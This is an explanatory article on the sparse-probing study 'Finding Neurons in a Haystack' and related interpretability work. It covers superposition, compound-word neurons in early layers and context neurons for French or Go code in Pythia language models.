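# "Finding Neurons in a Haystack": what sparse probing shows about superposition in language models

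## Superposition, and how a sparse probe looks for it

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), by Wes Gurnee, Neel Nanda and four colleagues, studies how language models represent properties of text in their neurons. The group tested seven models from one family on more than 100 properties, such as "this text is French" or "this token is a verb", to find how few neurons are needed to tell whether each property is present. They reported that early layers spread many word-level features over shared neurons, while middle layers have neurons that seem dedicated to one context, such as French or Go code. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, though individual features varied a good deal.

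### Neurons, and why a feature might line up with one

The models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token from the ones before it. For every token it carries a long vector, the residual stream, which is the running sum of all layers' outputs: each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each token separately and hold about two thirds of the parameters. Leaving attention aside, an MLP layer computes

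$$a = \mathrm{GELU}(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(h) + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + W_{\text{out}}\,a + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $\gamma$ rescales it, and GELU is a fixed curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and flattens very negative ones to about zero. A neuron is one entry of $a$, measured just after the GELU.

Entries of the residual stream do not count as neurons here, and the reason matters for everything that follows. Suppose someone rotated the whole residual stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. The model would behave essentially as before, so no single entry of the stream has a special claim to mean anything. That trick fails on the MLP activations, because GELU acts on each entry separately and rotating before it gives a different result from rotating after it. Two features that share a neuron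 also pass through the same GELU and disturb each other there. So if a layer has room, there is some reason to expect training to give each feature its own neuron. (A feature, for Gurnee and colleagues, is a property of the input that most people would recognise. They concede that the field has no agreed definition.)

### More features than neurons

There may not be room. One of the seven models, Pythia 1B, has 131,072 MLP neurons in total, and the names, phrases and facts on the internet far outnumber them. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks cope by representing more features than they have dimensions, with overlapping directions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with a network small enough to inspect fully. It squeezes $n$ feature values $x$ into $m < n$ dimensions and tries to rebuild them:

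$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training pushes $y$ towards $x$. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a later analysis of the same network, explains that up to $m$ represented features can be at right angles to one another, but beyond $m$ they have to overlap.

When features overlap, turning one on changes the readouts of others, which is called interference. For example, five features can be placed in two dimensions by spacing them 72 degrees apart around a circle, an arrangement that Gurnee and colleagues also use. When one feature is on, its own readout is 1 and each neighbour's is cos 72°, or about 0.31. A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU removes the false readings and leaves the true one at 0.69, which can be rescaled to 1. But when two features with a third between them are on, the absent middle feature has a readout of 0.62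 and the two real ones have readouts of 0.19 each. After the bias and ReLU, only the absent feature has a nonzero readout.

Superposition therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If two independent features each occur with probability $p$, the benefit of representing one of them grows in proportion to $p$, but the chance that they collide is $p^2$, so rare features can share dimensions with little interference. In the toy models, the most important features tended to get their own dimensions, while the many less important ones shared.

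*Toy Models of Superposition* offers evidence that real networks do the same. Like one of the toy models, real networks contain both clean and polysemantic neurons (neurons that activate for several unrelated features), often in the same layer. This evidence is fairly weak, because polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition.

Superposition is a property of a whole layer, which represents more features than it has neurons. Polysemanticity is a property of a single neuron that responds to more than one feature, and a single feature has a distributed representation if a combination of neurons encodes it. Imagine a layer with two neurons and two features, where one feature produces the activations (1, 0.5) and the other (0.5, 1). Both neurons are polysemantic and both features are distributed, but there is no superposition because two features fit into two dimensions. Heap, Lawson and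 colleagues (2025) add in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that even a network with random weights may have polysemantic neurons. Superposition can also occur without distributed representations. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each stand for one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. These neurons represent 200 features in superposition, though no feature needs more than one neuron, because the rest of the model can use the type of text to distinguish a neuron's two features.

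A method that examines one feature at a time can establish the local facts but not the global claim, which requires an argument about how many features there are.

The toy network above mostly stores features that have already been computed, which Gurnee and colleagues call representational superposition. An MLP layer in a real model, however, has to compute new features with too few neurons. They call this computational superposition, and they say researchers understand it less well because the GELU adds its own interference.

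### The probe, step by step

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a feature from a model's internal activations. A k-sparse probe may use at most $k$ neurons, and the procedure is short:

1. Label tokens: this one is a verb, this one is not.
2. Run the model on the text and record the activations of every neuron in one MLP layer.
3. Choose $k$ of those neurons.
4. Fit a logistic regression on their activations alone. It learns one weight per neuron plus an offset, and outputs a probability that the feature is present.
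5. Score the result on held-out data.

The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The chance level of F1 depends on the share $p$ of examples that are positive. A classifier that always answers "yes" scores $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.33 when one in five examples is positive and 0.67 when half are.

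Keeping $k$ small lets the probe pick out particular neurons. It also limits how much the probe can compute itself, so a good score is more likely to reflect something the model already represents. With $k=1$, the probe is just a threshold on one neuron.

Step 3 is the hard step because a layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons, which makes about 92 billion possible triples, and the best triple might not include the best single neuron. Gurnee and colleagues tried several ways to deal with this.

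The simplest way to choose $k$ neurons is mean difference, which subtracts each neuron's average activation on negative examples from its average on positive ones and keeps the $k$ neurons with the biggest gap. Adaptive thresholding starts from a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, refits, and repeats with a smaller $k$. "Finding Neurons in a Haystack" uses it for sweeps from 256 neurons down to one. Optimal sparse probing searches for the best classifier with at most $k$ nonzero weights and, given enough time, proves that no other subset does better on the training objective.

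That guarantee covers only the best subset of 50 preselected neurons in a layer, and only if the search finishes within its 60-second limit. To save computing time, the group first cut each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the highest mean difference, and to the top 50 for the optimal method. A search for the best three neurons therefore covers 19,600 possible triples. A neuron that is useless alone but valuable in a pair can be dropped before the search begins.

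The comparison below averages F1 on held-out data over models and features, using the best layer for each. It includes three other ways to rank neurons: an F-statistic, mutual information (how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label), and the weights of a probe trained on many neurons with a penalty on weight size.

| Way of choosing neurons | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Run time (seconds) |
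|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Penalised regression | 0.818 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The crude method does remarkably well. At one neuron, mean difference ties with the optimal search at a fraction of the time, and at eight it is about one point behind. Penalised regression even beats the "optimal" method at eight, presumably because of the 50-neuron filter and because the search often ran out of time at larger $k$. The random row deserves as much attention as the others. Eight neurons picked blindly reach 0.755, so information about these features is all over the layer, and a decent score from a handful of neurons is no sign that the model set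 them aside for the feature. (Taking the best layer also flatters every row, the random one included.)

### Models and text

The seven models belong to Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same large text collection, the Pile, in the same order. They range from 70 million parameters (6 layers, 12,288 neurons) to 6.9 billion (32 layers, 524,288 neurons). The shared training data and order make it unusually easy to isolate the effect of size, but every result comes from one architecture and one dataset.

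The features fall into ten categories. Three concern the whole text: its natural language, its programming language, and which part of the Pile it comes from. Four concern grammar or spelling: part of speech, grammatical dependency, word form (such as tense), and surface features such as capital letters. The other three are compound words like "social security", elements of LaTeX documents, and facts about named people, such as their occupation. Positives make up between 11% and 50% of the examples, depending on the category, so a probe that always answered "yes" would score between 0.20 and 0.67.

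For the whole-text features, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the sequence, usually 512 tokens, and probed the averages. This avoids having to guess which tokens a French neuron should activate on, but a neuron that activates only on French nouns would also raise the average. They therefore recorded token-by-token activations for the neurons they singled out. It is harder to rule out that a probe for one language could pick up something about the speakers' style or topics, because all the natural-language texts are European Parliament proceedings.

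### How a good score can mislead

A probe only learns to separate the positives from the negatives in its dataset. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a feature they call is_politician. If the dataset contains only names of people, some politicians and some not, a neuron that responds to political content in general will separate the two groups. If the negatives are random tokens, a neuron that responds to people in general will do so, since few random tokens are names. The researcher therefore has to think beforehand of examples that closely resemble the feature without having it, and include them among the negatives.

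High recall with low precision suggests that a neuron represents something broader than the probe's label, or that it is polysemantic. High precision with low recall suggests that it represents something narrower. In Pythia 6.9B, one neuron activated on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Another activated on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Both patterns are fairly regular, but neither matches a standard grammatical category. Good scores from a probe that uses several neurons are also ambiguous, because they can come from superposition or from composition, where a feature combines simpler ones that each have their own neuron.

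One neuron identified titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose a corpus of a million tokens has 1,000 title tokens and 1,200 heading tokens, and the neuron activates on all of them and nothing else. A dataset with all the title tokens and 3,000 random others will contain about four heading tokens, so the probe makes about four mistakes and its precision is above 99%. In the full corpus, however, 55% of the neuron's activations are on headings. Random negatives include few examples of any rare feature, and the other features a seemingly clean neuron might respond to are rare. Checking for them requires raw counts of the neuron's activations over a lot of ordinary text.

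### Untrained networks

A later paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), makes a criticism that applies even when the labels are good. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had deliberately not corrected for the thousands of comparisons involved. The paper argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because probes and other tools return plausible findings even on networks with random weights.

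The proposed remedy is to run the same probe on many randomised copies of the network and check whether the trained one does better. In a test with 100 randomised copies of BERT, an older language model, probes on every trained layer predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. The third test used Pythia 160M, one of the seven models from 2023, to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, already explained about 45% of the variance. This fell to about 38% after a pass through randomised layers, while the trained layers ended clearly higher.

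The trained models may still contain the information. Much of it is present in the tokens and passes through random layers, so a probe can succeed on a layer even though the input supplied the information.

The preprint of the 2023 study reports no such control. Gurnee and colleagues compared their chosen neurons with random neurons, random projections of the activations and, in the compound-word tests, random bases (directions that mix all the neurons of a layer). All of these comparisons keep the trained weights. They test whether single neurons are special within a trained layer, which is the right question for sparsity, but they do not show how much of a score comes from training.

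The features a probe is most likely to find even in an untrained model are probably those that can be read off the token itself, such as capital letters and much of part of speech. Averaging activations over many tokens may add the language features to that list. Even an untrained neuron that reacts only to token identity will have different averages over 500 French tokens and 500 English ones, and a search through thousands of neurons will find the one with the widest gap. Ablation is better evidence for the language neurons. It means fixing a neuron at zero and checking whether the model's predictions get worse, and an untrained model has no predictive skill to lose.

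### The same probe on sparse autoencoder units

If features overlap across neurons, one response is to try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that learns to represent a model's activations with a few active units from a large dictionary, in the hope that each unit matches one feature. Sparse probing works the same way on an SAE, except that the probe uses $k$ of these units instead of $k$ neurons.

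In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels, Nanda and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help with a practical task. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and recorded the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B on the last token of each text. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE units whose mean activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression on them. They compared these SAE probes with five ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations. For most comparisons, they imagined a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the options raised the test score.

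With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs were expected to do better under harder conditions, so the study tested four: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test texts that differ from the training texts. SAEs gave no consistent gain in any of them. In one example of failure, a unit detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 where 0.5 is chance, but scored 0.64 when the texts were in French.

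They also re-examined an earlier positive result. SAE probes on the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. That figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token in the text, but fell to 8.7% when the baselines could too. These results show that SAE units make no better classifiers than the raw activations. They don't measure whether SAE units are easier to understand. They also don't compare SAE units with single MLP neurons, because the baselines used the whole activation vector.

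Sparse probing has become a standard way to evaluate SAEs and is one of the metrics in the benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025). *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the suite and found that a version of sparse probing built on the 113 datasets was the most reliable metric tested. Its results differed by about 0.2% between repeated runs on the same SAE, but it did poorly at distinguishing variants of one SAE design.

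A probing result can be reliable without being meaningful, though. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with some parts frozen at random values or held close to them. These scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for fully trained SAEs and 0.50 for guessing. The SAE dictionaries for the smaller of two test models had 73,728 units, so some will match a concept by chance. Picking the best of 8,192 neurons carries the same risk on a smaller scale.

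## Early layers: word pairs encoded across shared neurons

Gurnee and colleagues' strongest evidence for superposition comes from word pairs such as "social security". A Pythia model receives this phrase as two tokens, neither of which has much to do with pensions on its own. Single words can also be split, depending on their spacing and capitals. "Harvard" is one token after a space, but becomes "Har" and "vard" without one. The model has to merge such pieces into units with their own meaning, a process researchers call detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who in 2022 found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", a word their tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian".

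Word pairs are among the features that far outnumber a model's neurons. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, though most are nonsense.

### Twenty-one pairs and their near misses

Gurnee and colleagues started from the thousand most frequent word pairs in the Pile's test set. They dropped every pair in which either word predicted the other with a probability of 0.3 or more, then hand-picked the pairs that mean something quite different from their parts. That left 21, including "prime factors", "living room", "side effects" and "social security".

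For each word pair, the researchers collected 2,000 snippets of 24 tokens that end in the pair, 4,000 that end in the first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that end in the second word preceded by a different word. This would give 210,000 snippets, but the dataset has 167,959, so some pairs presumably had fewer. The probe uses only the activations on the last token.

A neuron that responds only to "security" can't distinguish "social security" from near misses such as "national security", which ends in the same token. A successful neuron has to combine the current token with information that attention has copied from the previous one. The first MLP layer of a Pythia model cannot do this because Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so the first MLP receives only the current token. The search therefore starts at layer 1, the second layer.

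What such a neuron computes is roughly a logical AND. Let $s$ be 1 if the previous token is "social" and $t$ be 1 if the current token is "security". Then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s + t - 1)$$

is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise.

For each of the 21 pairs, the probes found many single neurons that separated the pair from its near misses almost perfectly. But when Gurnee and colleagues recorded the same neurons on 300 million tokens of ordinary text, the neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. The probe results alone would have wrongly suggested that these neurons were dedicated to the pairs.

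The main example is neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model (70M.L1.N111). It activates on "prime factors" and on "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant"). In a larger sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the "he" of German words that start with "Schönhe", such as *Schönheit*, "beauty". Someone could mistake it for a detector of one German word by looking only at the top 20 examples, or of "prime factors" by looking only at the probe's score. All of the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, as expected of neurons that respond to more than the probe's label.

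### Adding up three neurons

A neuron with so many triggers cannot by itself indicate whether "social security" is present. Gurnee and colleagues took three neurons from one layer that all respond to the phrase and mostly do not respond to its near misses. Each neuron has other triggers, some of which activate it more strongly than "social security" does, but the sum of the three activations separated the phrase almost completely from every other token combination they observed. They give similar plots for all 21 pairs, from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B, and believe this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

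An invented example shows why the sum works:

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| prime factors | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| living room | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| credit card | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| trial court | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| side effects | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| high school | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

No threshold on neuron A can isolate "social security", because "prime factors" and "living room" both activate it more strongly. The same is true of B and C. But "social security" is the only trigger shared by all three neurons, so a threshold of 7 on the sum of their activations isolates it.

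Every phrase can have its own trio in this way. For example, nine neurons in a three-by-three grid can encode 12 phrases, with one phrase assigned to each of the three rows, three columns, and six diagonals that wrap around the edges. Any two of these lines share at most one neuron. If each neuron on a phrase's line has activation 1 when the phrase occurs, the phrase's own sum is 3 and no other phrase's sum exceeds 1. If any two trios can share at most one neuron, a layer of 8,192 neurons, the size in Pythia 1B, has room for about 11 million trios, with each neuron in about 4,100 of them.

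Ordinary training can produce codes like this. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks, mostly with a single hidden layer, to evaluate logical formulas. In their account, each feature's code is a set of several neurons, each of which separately computes the same AND. Different features' codes share neurons but overlap little. They could read some of these codes from the signs of the weights. When they made the formulas larger, the codes eventually no longer fit and accuracy broke down. These networks never processed language, so the results don't show that training produced such codes in Pythia.

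In Pythia itself, the evidence shows that the sum of the neurons' activations distinguishes the phrase from other text. Gurnee and colleagues report no ablation of the compound-word neurons, so it remains unclear whether later layers use this sum.

### Why word pairs can share neurons cheaply

Features that share neurons can interfere with each other in two ways. If the directions of two features, A and B, overlap by 0.3, the readout for A is 1 when only A is present, 0.3 when only B is, and 1.3 when both are. Word pairs have only the milder kind of interference, which occurs when one feature is present without the other.

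Alternating interference is the problem of telling that feature A is absent when feature B is present. As in the five-feature example, a negative bias, a ReLU and rescaling solve it by turning 0.3 into 0 and keeping 1 at 1.

Simultaneous interference arises when both features are present. The same correction then gives 1.43, which overstates A's strength by almost half. To fix this, the model would have to map 1 and 1.3 to the same value and 0.3 to a different one. GELU is poorly suited to this because it lets large values through nearly unchanged.

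For independent features, simultaneous interference is the collision with probability $p^2$ that makes sharing cheap when features are rare. For word pairs it is not just rare but impossible. Only one pair can end at any given token, so "social security" and "prime factors" never compete for the same activations. In the nine-neuron grid, three phrases that occupied the three rows would together switch on every neuron, and all 12 phrases would seem to be present. If the phrases are word pairs, this can't happen. (It can happen to some extent with phrases of different lengths, since a pair and a longer phrase may end on the same token.)

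Word pairs are also either present or absent. A feature that varies in strength is harder to encode across shared neurons, because a weak instance of it can look like strong interference from another feature.

### Neurons against random directions

Features can also be spread over several neurons without superposition, if they lie along arbitrary directions in the layer. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues compared the neurons of Pythia 1B with random mixtures of them. For each word pair, they took the 100 neurons with the largest mean difference, trained a separate one-neuron probe on each, and kept the 50 best scores. They then multiplied the layer's activations by a random square matrix, so that each new coordinate mixed all the neurons, and repeated the procedure, averaging the results over five such matrices.

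Single neurons predicted the word pairs better than the random directions did in the early layers tested. Usually between one and five neurons stood out, but all of the top 50 had high F1 scores. Probes with several neurons also generally had lower error on held-out data when they used real neurons instead of random directions. Adding neurons steadily reduced this error up to a kink, after which more neurons brought no improvement. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the kink may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a pair. This could well be more than the few needed to classify it, since later layers benefit from a wide gap between true and false cases.

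The test makes it unlikely that the neurons are arbitrary coordinates. But a layer could also pass it with fewer features than neurons, if each feature were spread over a handful of neurons. The case for superposition therefore still depends on the separate argument that features outnumber neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues think the comparison probably understates the advantage of real neurons. The probes only had to reject near misses, not all the other phrases that trigger the same neurons. Clues from the surrounding text may also have helped the random directions.

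### A signature in the weights

The group also looked for superposition in the weights, without running any text through the models. Their prediction comes from an idealised case in which $n$ features, exactly one of which is present at a time, have to fit into two dimensions. Feature $i$ gets a direction on a circle of radius $\alpha$:

$$w_i = \alpha\left(\cos\frac{2\pi i}{n},\ \sin\frac{2\pi i}{n}\right)$$

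When feature $i$ is present, the readout for feature $j$, before the ReLU, is

$$\alpha^2\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(i-j)}{n}\right) + b$$

Perfect recovery requires a readout of 1 for the feature itself and 0 for its nearest neighbours on the circle. (Features further away then get negative readouts, which the ReLU removes.) This gives two equations:

$$\alpha^2 + b = 1, \qquad \alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi}{n} + b = 0$$

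Subtracting the second from the first yields

$$\alpha^2\left(1-\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\right) = 1, \qquad b = -\alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

For five features, $\alpha^2$ is about 1.45 and $b$ about −0.45. This is the earlier arrangement at 72 degrees, with the rescaling built into the weights. For 100 features, $\alpha^2$ is about 507 and $b$ about −506. Neighbours are only 3.6 degrees apart, so their raw readouts differ by just 0.2%, and the weights have to amplify that difference to a full unit. This makes the scheme extremely fragile. If the input is 0.2% too strong, both neighbours of the true feature also appear fully present.

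More crowding means larger weights and a more negative bias. Gurnee and colleagues combined the two by multiplying each neuron's bias by the length of its input weight vector. (Their printed formula for this product in the idealised case gives only the bias, omitting a factor of $\alpha$. Both expressions fall as $n$ grows, so the prediction is unaffected.) In all seven models, the early layers stood out for their large weights and strongly negative biases. Roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers fit this pattern, and they concluded that these layers use substantially more superposition than the rest.

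"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" notes that its construction describes superposition in the residual stream and assumes one neuron per feature, which superposition among neurons rules out. The paper treats a similar clean-up mechanism as likely when neurons are scarcer, but does not derive it. It also acknowledges that something else could produce the same weights, and that other forms of superposition might not produce them.

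A negative bias may well serve to filter out interference, which even a neuron that responds to a single feature has to do when its input is crowded. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks to recover 512 features from 64 dimensions. Neurons that responded to a single feature ended up with moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases.

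Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found something similar in real language models, including Pythia 160M. They looked for "universal" neurons, which activate on the same inputs in models trained from different random starting points. These neurons typically had larger weights and more negative biases than others in the same layer, and the activation patterns the researchers expected of monosemantic neurons. The 2023 study, which had the same lead author, had associated much the same weights with polysemantic neurons. Both findings can be true because the 2023 study compares layers, while the 2024 study compares neurons within a layer. But a negative bias seems to indicate mainly that a neuron fires rarely and has a crowded input, not that it shares its output among many features.

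*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) argues that early layers are less crowded than later ones. The paper studied Meta's OPT models, which have up to 66 billion parameters. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on over 20 million tokens of varied text. Many of the others were reserved for particular tokens or short sequences. That model had 5,351 neurons that each detected one to five tokens, usually variants of one word. Voita and colleagues reason that simple word patterns are few enough for a large model to give some of them their own neurons, while the finer shades of meaning in later layers are too numerous.

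If most of a layer's neurons are idle, it is hard to see why word pairs would have to share the rest. The conflict is less serious if the idle neurons respond to patterns too rare to appear in 20 million tokens, which Voita and colleagues acknowledge is possible. The proportion of idle neurons also grows with model size, so it may be lower in the 2023 study's Pythia models, the largest of which is almost ten times smaller than Voita and colleagues' largest model. Still, their results make it risky to extend the crowding explanation from Pythia to larger models.

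### Do early layers really merge tokens?

Later work gives much stronger evidence that early layers merge tokens into words than that they do so in superposition. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers from Pythia and GPT-2 models. Deleting a middle layer usually did little damage, but deleting the first was catastrophic. Attention in the early layers also concentrated on the previous five tokens, as expected if these layers combine neighbouring tokens.

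Kamoda and colleagues reached a compatible result from the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer alone. These weights favour tokens that are nearby and belong together. For the fragment "tarian", one attention head gives its highest score to "Liber".

The merged word can also be read out. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took a single vector from Llama 2 7B, its internal state on the last token of a word that its tokenizer splits, inserted it into a new prompt, and asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced all the pieces in 64% of cases. But 22.6% of the words could not be recovered from any layer, so the model's internal vocabulary seems to have gaps. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to assemble the beginnings of a word step by step before the whole word.

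Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested this most directly in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, by intervening on the process in 12 models. They artificially split words that are normally one token and measured how closely the model's late internal state on the last fragment resembled its state on the intact word. Some splits succeeded, such as "po" + "or" for "poor", while others failed, such as "err" + "or" for "error". Both splits end in the same fragment, so any difference must come from what attention brings over from the first fragment. In Llama 2 7B, they copied the attention output of layer 1 from successful runs into failed ones. On average, this closed 53% of the gap between failure and a full reconstruction of the successful run's word. It closed only about 6% of the gap for ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", under a slightly different measure.

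They also paired splits that begin with the same fragment, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". For these pairs, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53%. So attention delivers the earlier fragment and the MLP combines it with the current one, as the AND neuron requires.

In Pythia 410M, 1B and 6.9B, three of the 12 models, the state on a word's last piece had closed 80% of the gap by layer 3 for words split into two pieces, and by layer 6 for words split into four. Merging therefore seems to take a fixed number of layers rather than a fixed share of the network. This is slightly at odds with a weight signature that covers the first quarter of every model.

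Busigin and Pinter also scaled the output of layer 1's MLP up and down, and reconstruction quality changed smoothly. They take this as evidence against a lookup in which the MLP either retrieves a stored word or doesn't. The result is weaker evidence against neurons that act as thresholds, because the scaling happens after the layer's nonlinearity and affects all neurons together.

None of these experiments measures how many neurons are involved or whether different words share them. Busigin and Pinter's method also cannot handle expressions like "social security", which have no single-token version to use as a reference. The merging is well established, but the evidence that it uses shared neurons still rests mainly on the sums and weights reported in 2023.

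Early layers also do more than merging. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to properties of the surrounding text. These neurons draw on attention heads that, in effect, summarize the preceding words by adding up information from them.

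## Middle layers and model size: neurons for languages, code and facts

Word pairs are well suited to sharing neurons, but Gurnee and colleagues expected context features to be poorly suited to it. Context features, such as "this text is French" or "this is Python code", describe most or all of the tokens in a passage.

A context feature matters for predicting nearly every token in the passage, so interference with it harms many predictions. Like the most important features in the toy models, it may therefore get its own neuron. Context features are also harder to detect. The model can detect "social security" from two tokens, but the evidence that a text is French comes in many small pieces, such as accents, articles and word endings. The model may therefore treat "is French" as something like a probability, which would make it harder for the feature to share neurons. Finally, context features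 can occur together, as when a patent contains code, so they can interfere with each other in a way that word pairs avoid.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument. Even an important feature could share a neuron with rare features that almost never occur alongside it, because they would cause little interference.

### Neurons for French, Go and patents

The group probed for nine natural languages, nine programming and markup languages, and nine of the collections that make up the Pile. Their main examples are a neuron for French, one for the programming language Go, and one for documents from the US patent office. Each neuron is active on most tokens in its own context and on few tokens elsewhere.

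One function of these neurons may be to distinguish identical tokens in different languages. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but neuron 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia 1B (1B.L6.N3108) activates on it only in Go code. Since the token is the same, the difference must come from information that attention has brought in from the surrounding text. The distinction is useful because different tokens tend to follow "return" in different languages. The same problem arises in natural languages, where "die" is a very common article in German but refers to death or dice in English.

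### What happens when one neuron is zeroed

To find out whether the models use these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues set them to zero one at a time and measured the change in loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Zeroing a single neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the 70M model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model.

If the loss was 3 before the ablation (an assumed value, using natural logarithms), an 8% rise lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 21%, and a 0.2% rise lowers it by about 0.6%.

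The loss on other kinds of text barely changed. This adds little evidence that the neuron is specialised beyond what its activations already show, because a French neuron is already close to zero on English text and fixing it at zero there does almost nothing. The rise in loss on French text is more informative, because it shows that the rest of the small model relies on the neuron.

The drop from 8% to 0.2% is harder to interpret. The paper does not specify which text the 0.2% refers to, and all the context neurons it displays from the 6.9B model identify data sources such as patents, so the comparison may be between French and something else. Even if both figures are for French, each neuron may contribute less in the larger model, which has about 43 times as many neurons and shows an effect 40 times smaller. And the probe selects the neuron that best separates the texts, which may not be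 the one the model relies on most.

Another possibility is that several neurons do the same job. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, give an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. After "an", six neurons in six layers promote words that begin with a vowel. The researchers switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers, then removed members of the group and used KL divergence to measure how far the predictions moved from the original (zero means no change). The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons in place, between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one removed, and 4.56 with all six removed.

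Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Not every group of neurons works this way. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. But redundant voting shows that a small group can have a large effect even when one of its neurons has only a tiny effect. Zeroing several French neurons together would test this in Pythia, but the 2023 study reports no such experiment.

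### Why "monosemantic" remains unproven

Gurnee and colleagues think their context neurons are probably monosemantic, meaning that each activates for exactly one feature, but they don't claim to have shown it. Known exceptions include the many code neurons that are inactive inside comments and the French neuron, which also activates in non-French text on French names and words strongly associated with France.

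Whether these count as errors depends on what the feature is. The Go neuron doesn't activate on comments, which is a mistake if its feature is "text in a Go file" but correct if it is "Go code that a computer will execute". People have no agreed boundary for "French" either, and a model's features may have boundaries that don't match any category we have a name for.

Rare triggers are a bigger obstacle. Suppose a French neuron also responds to something unrelated that occurs once in 100 million tokens. A random sample of 10 million tokens will miss it about 90% of the time, and even if the sample contains it, one extra activation will barely change the averages. Gurnee and colleagues see only one remedy, which is to inspect the neuron's strongest activations in text that should contain little French.

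### The German neuron's circuit

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, worked out what one context neuron does inside Pythia 70M. Neuron 669 in layer 3 separates German from English text with an F1 of 0.97. Fixing the neuron at its average value on English text raised the loss on German text by more than 10%.

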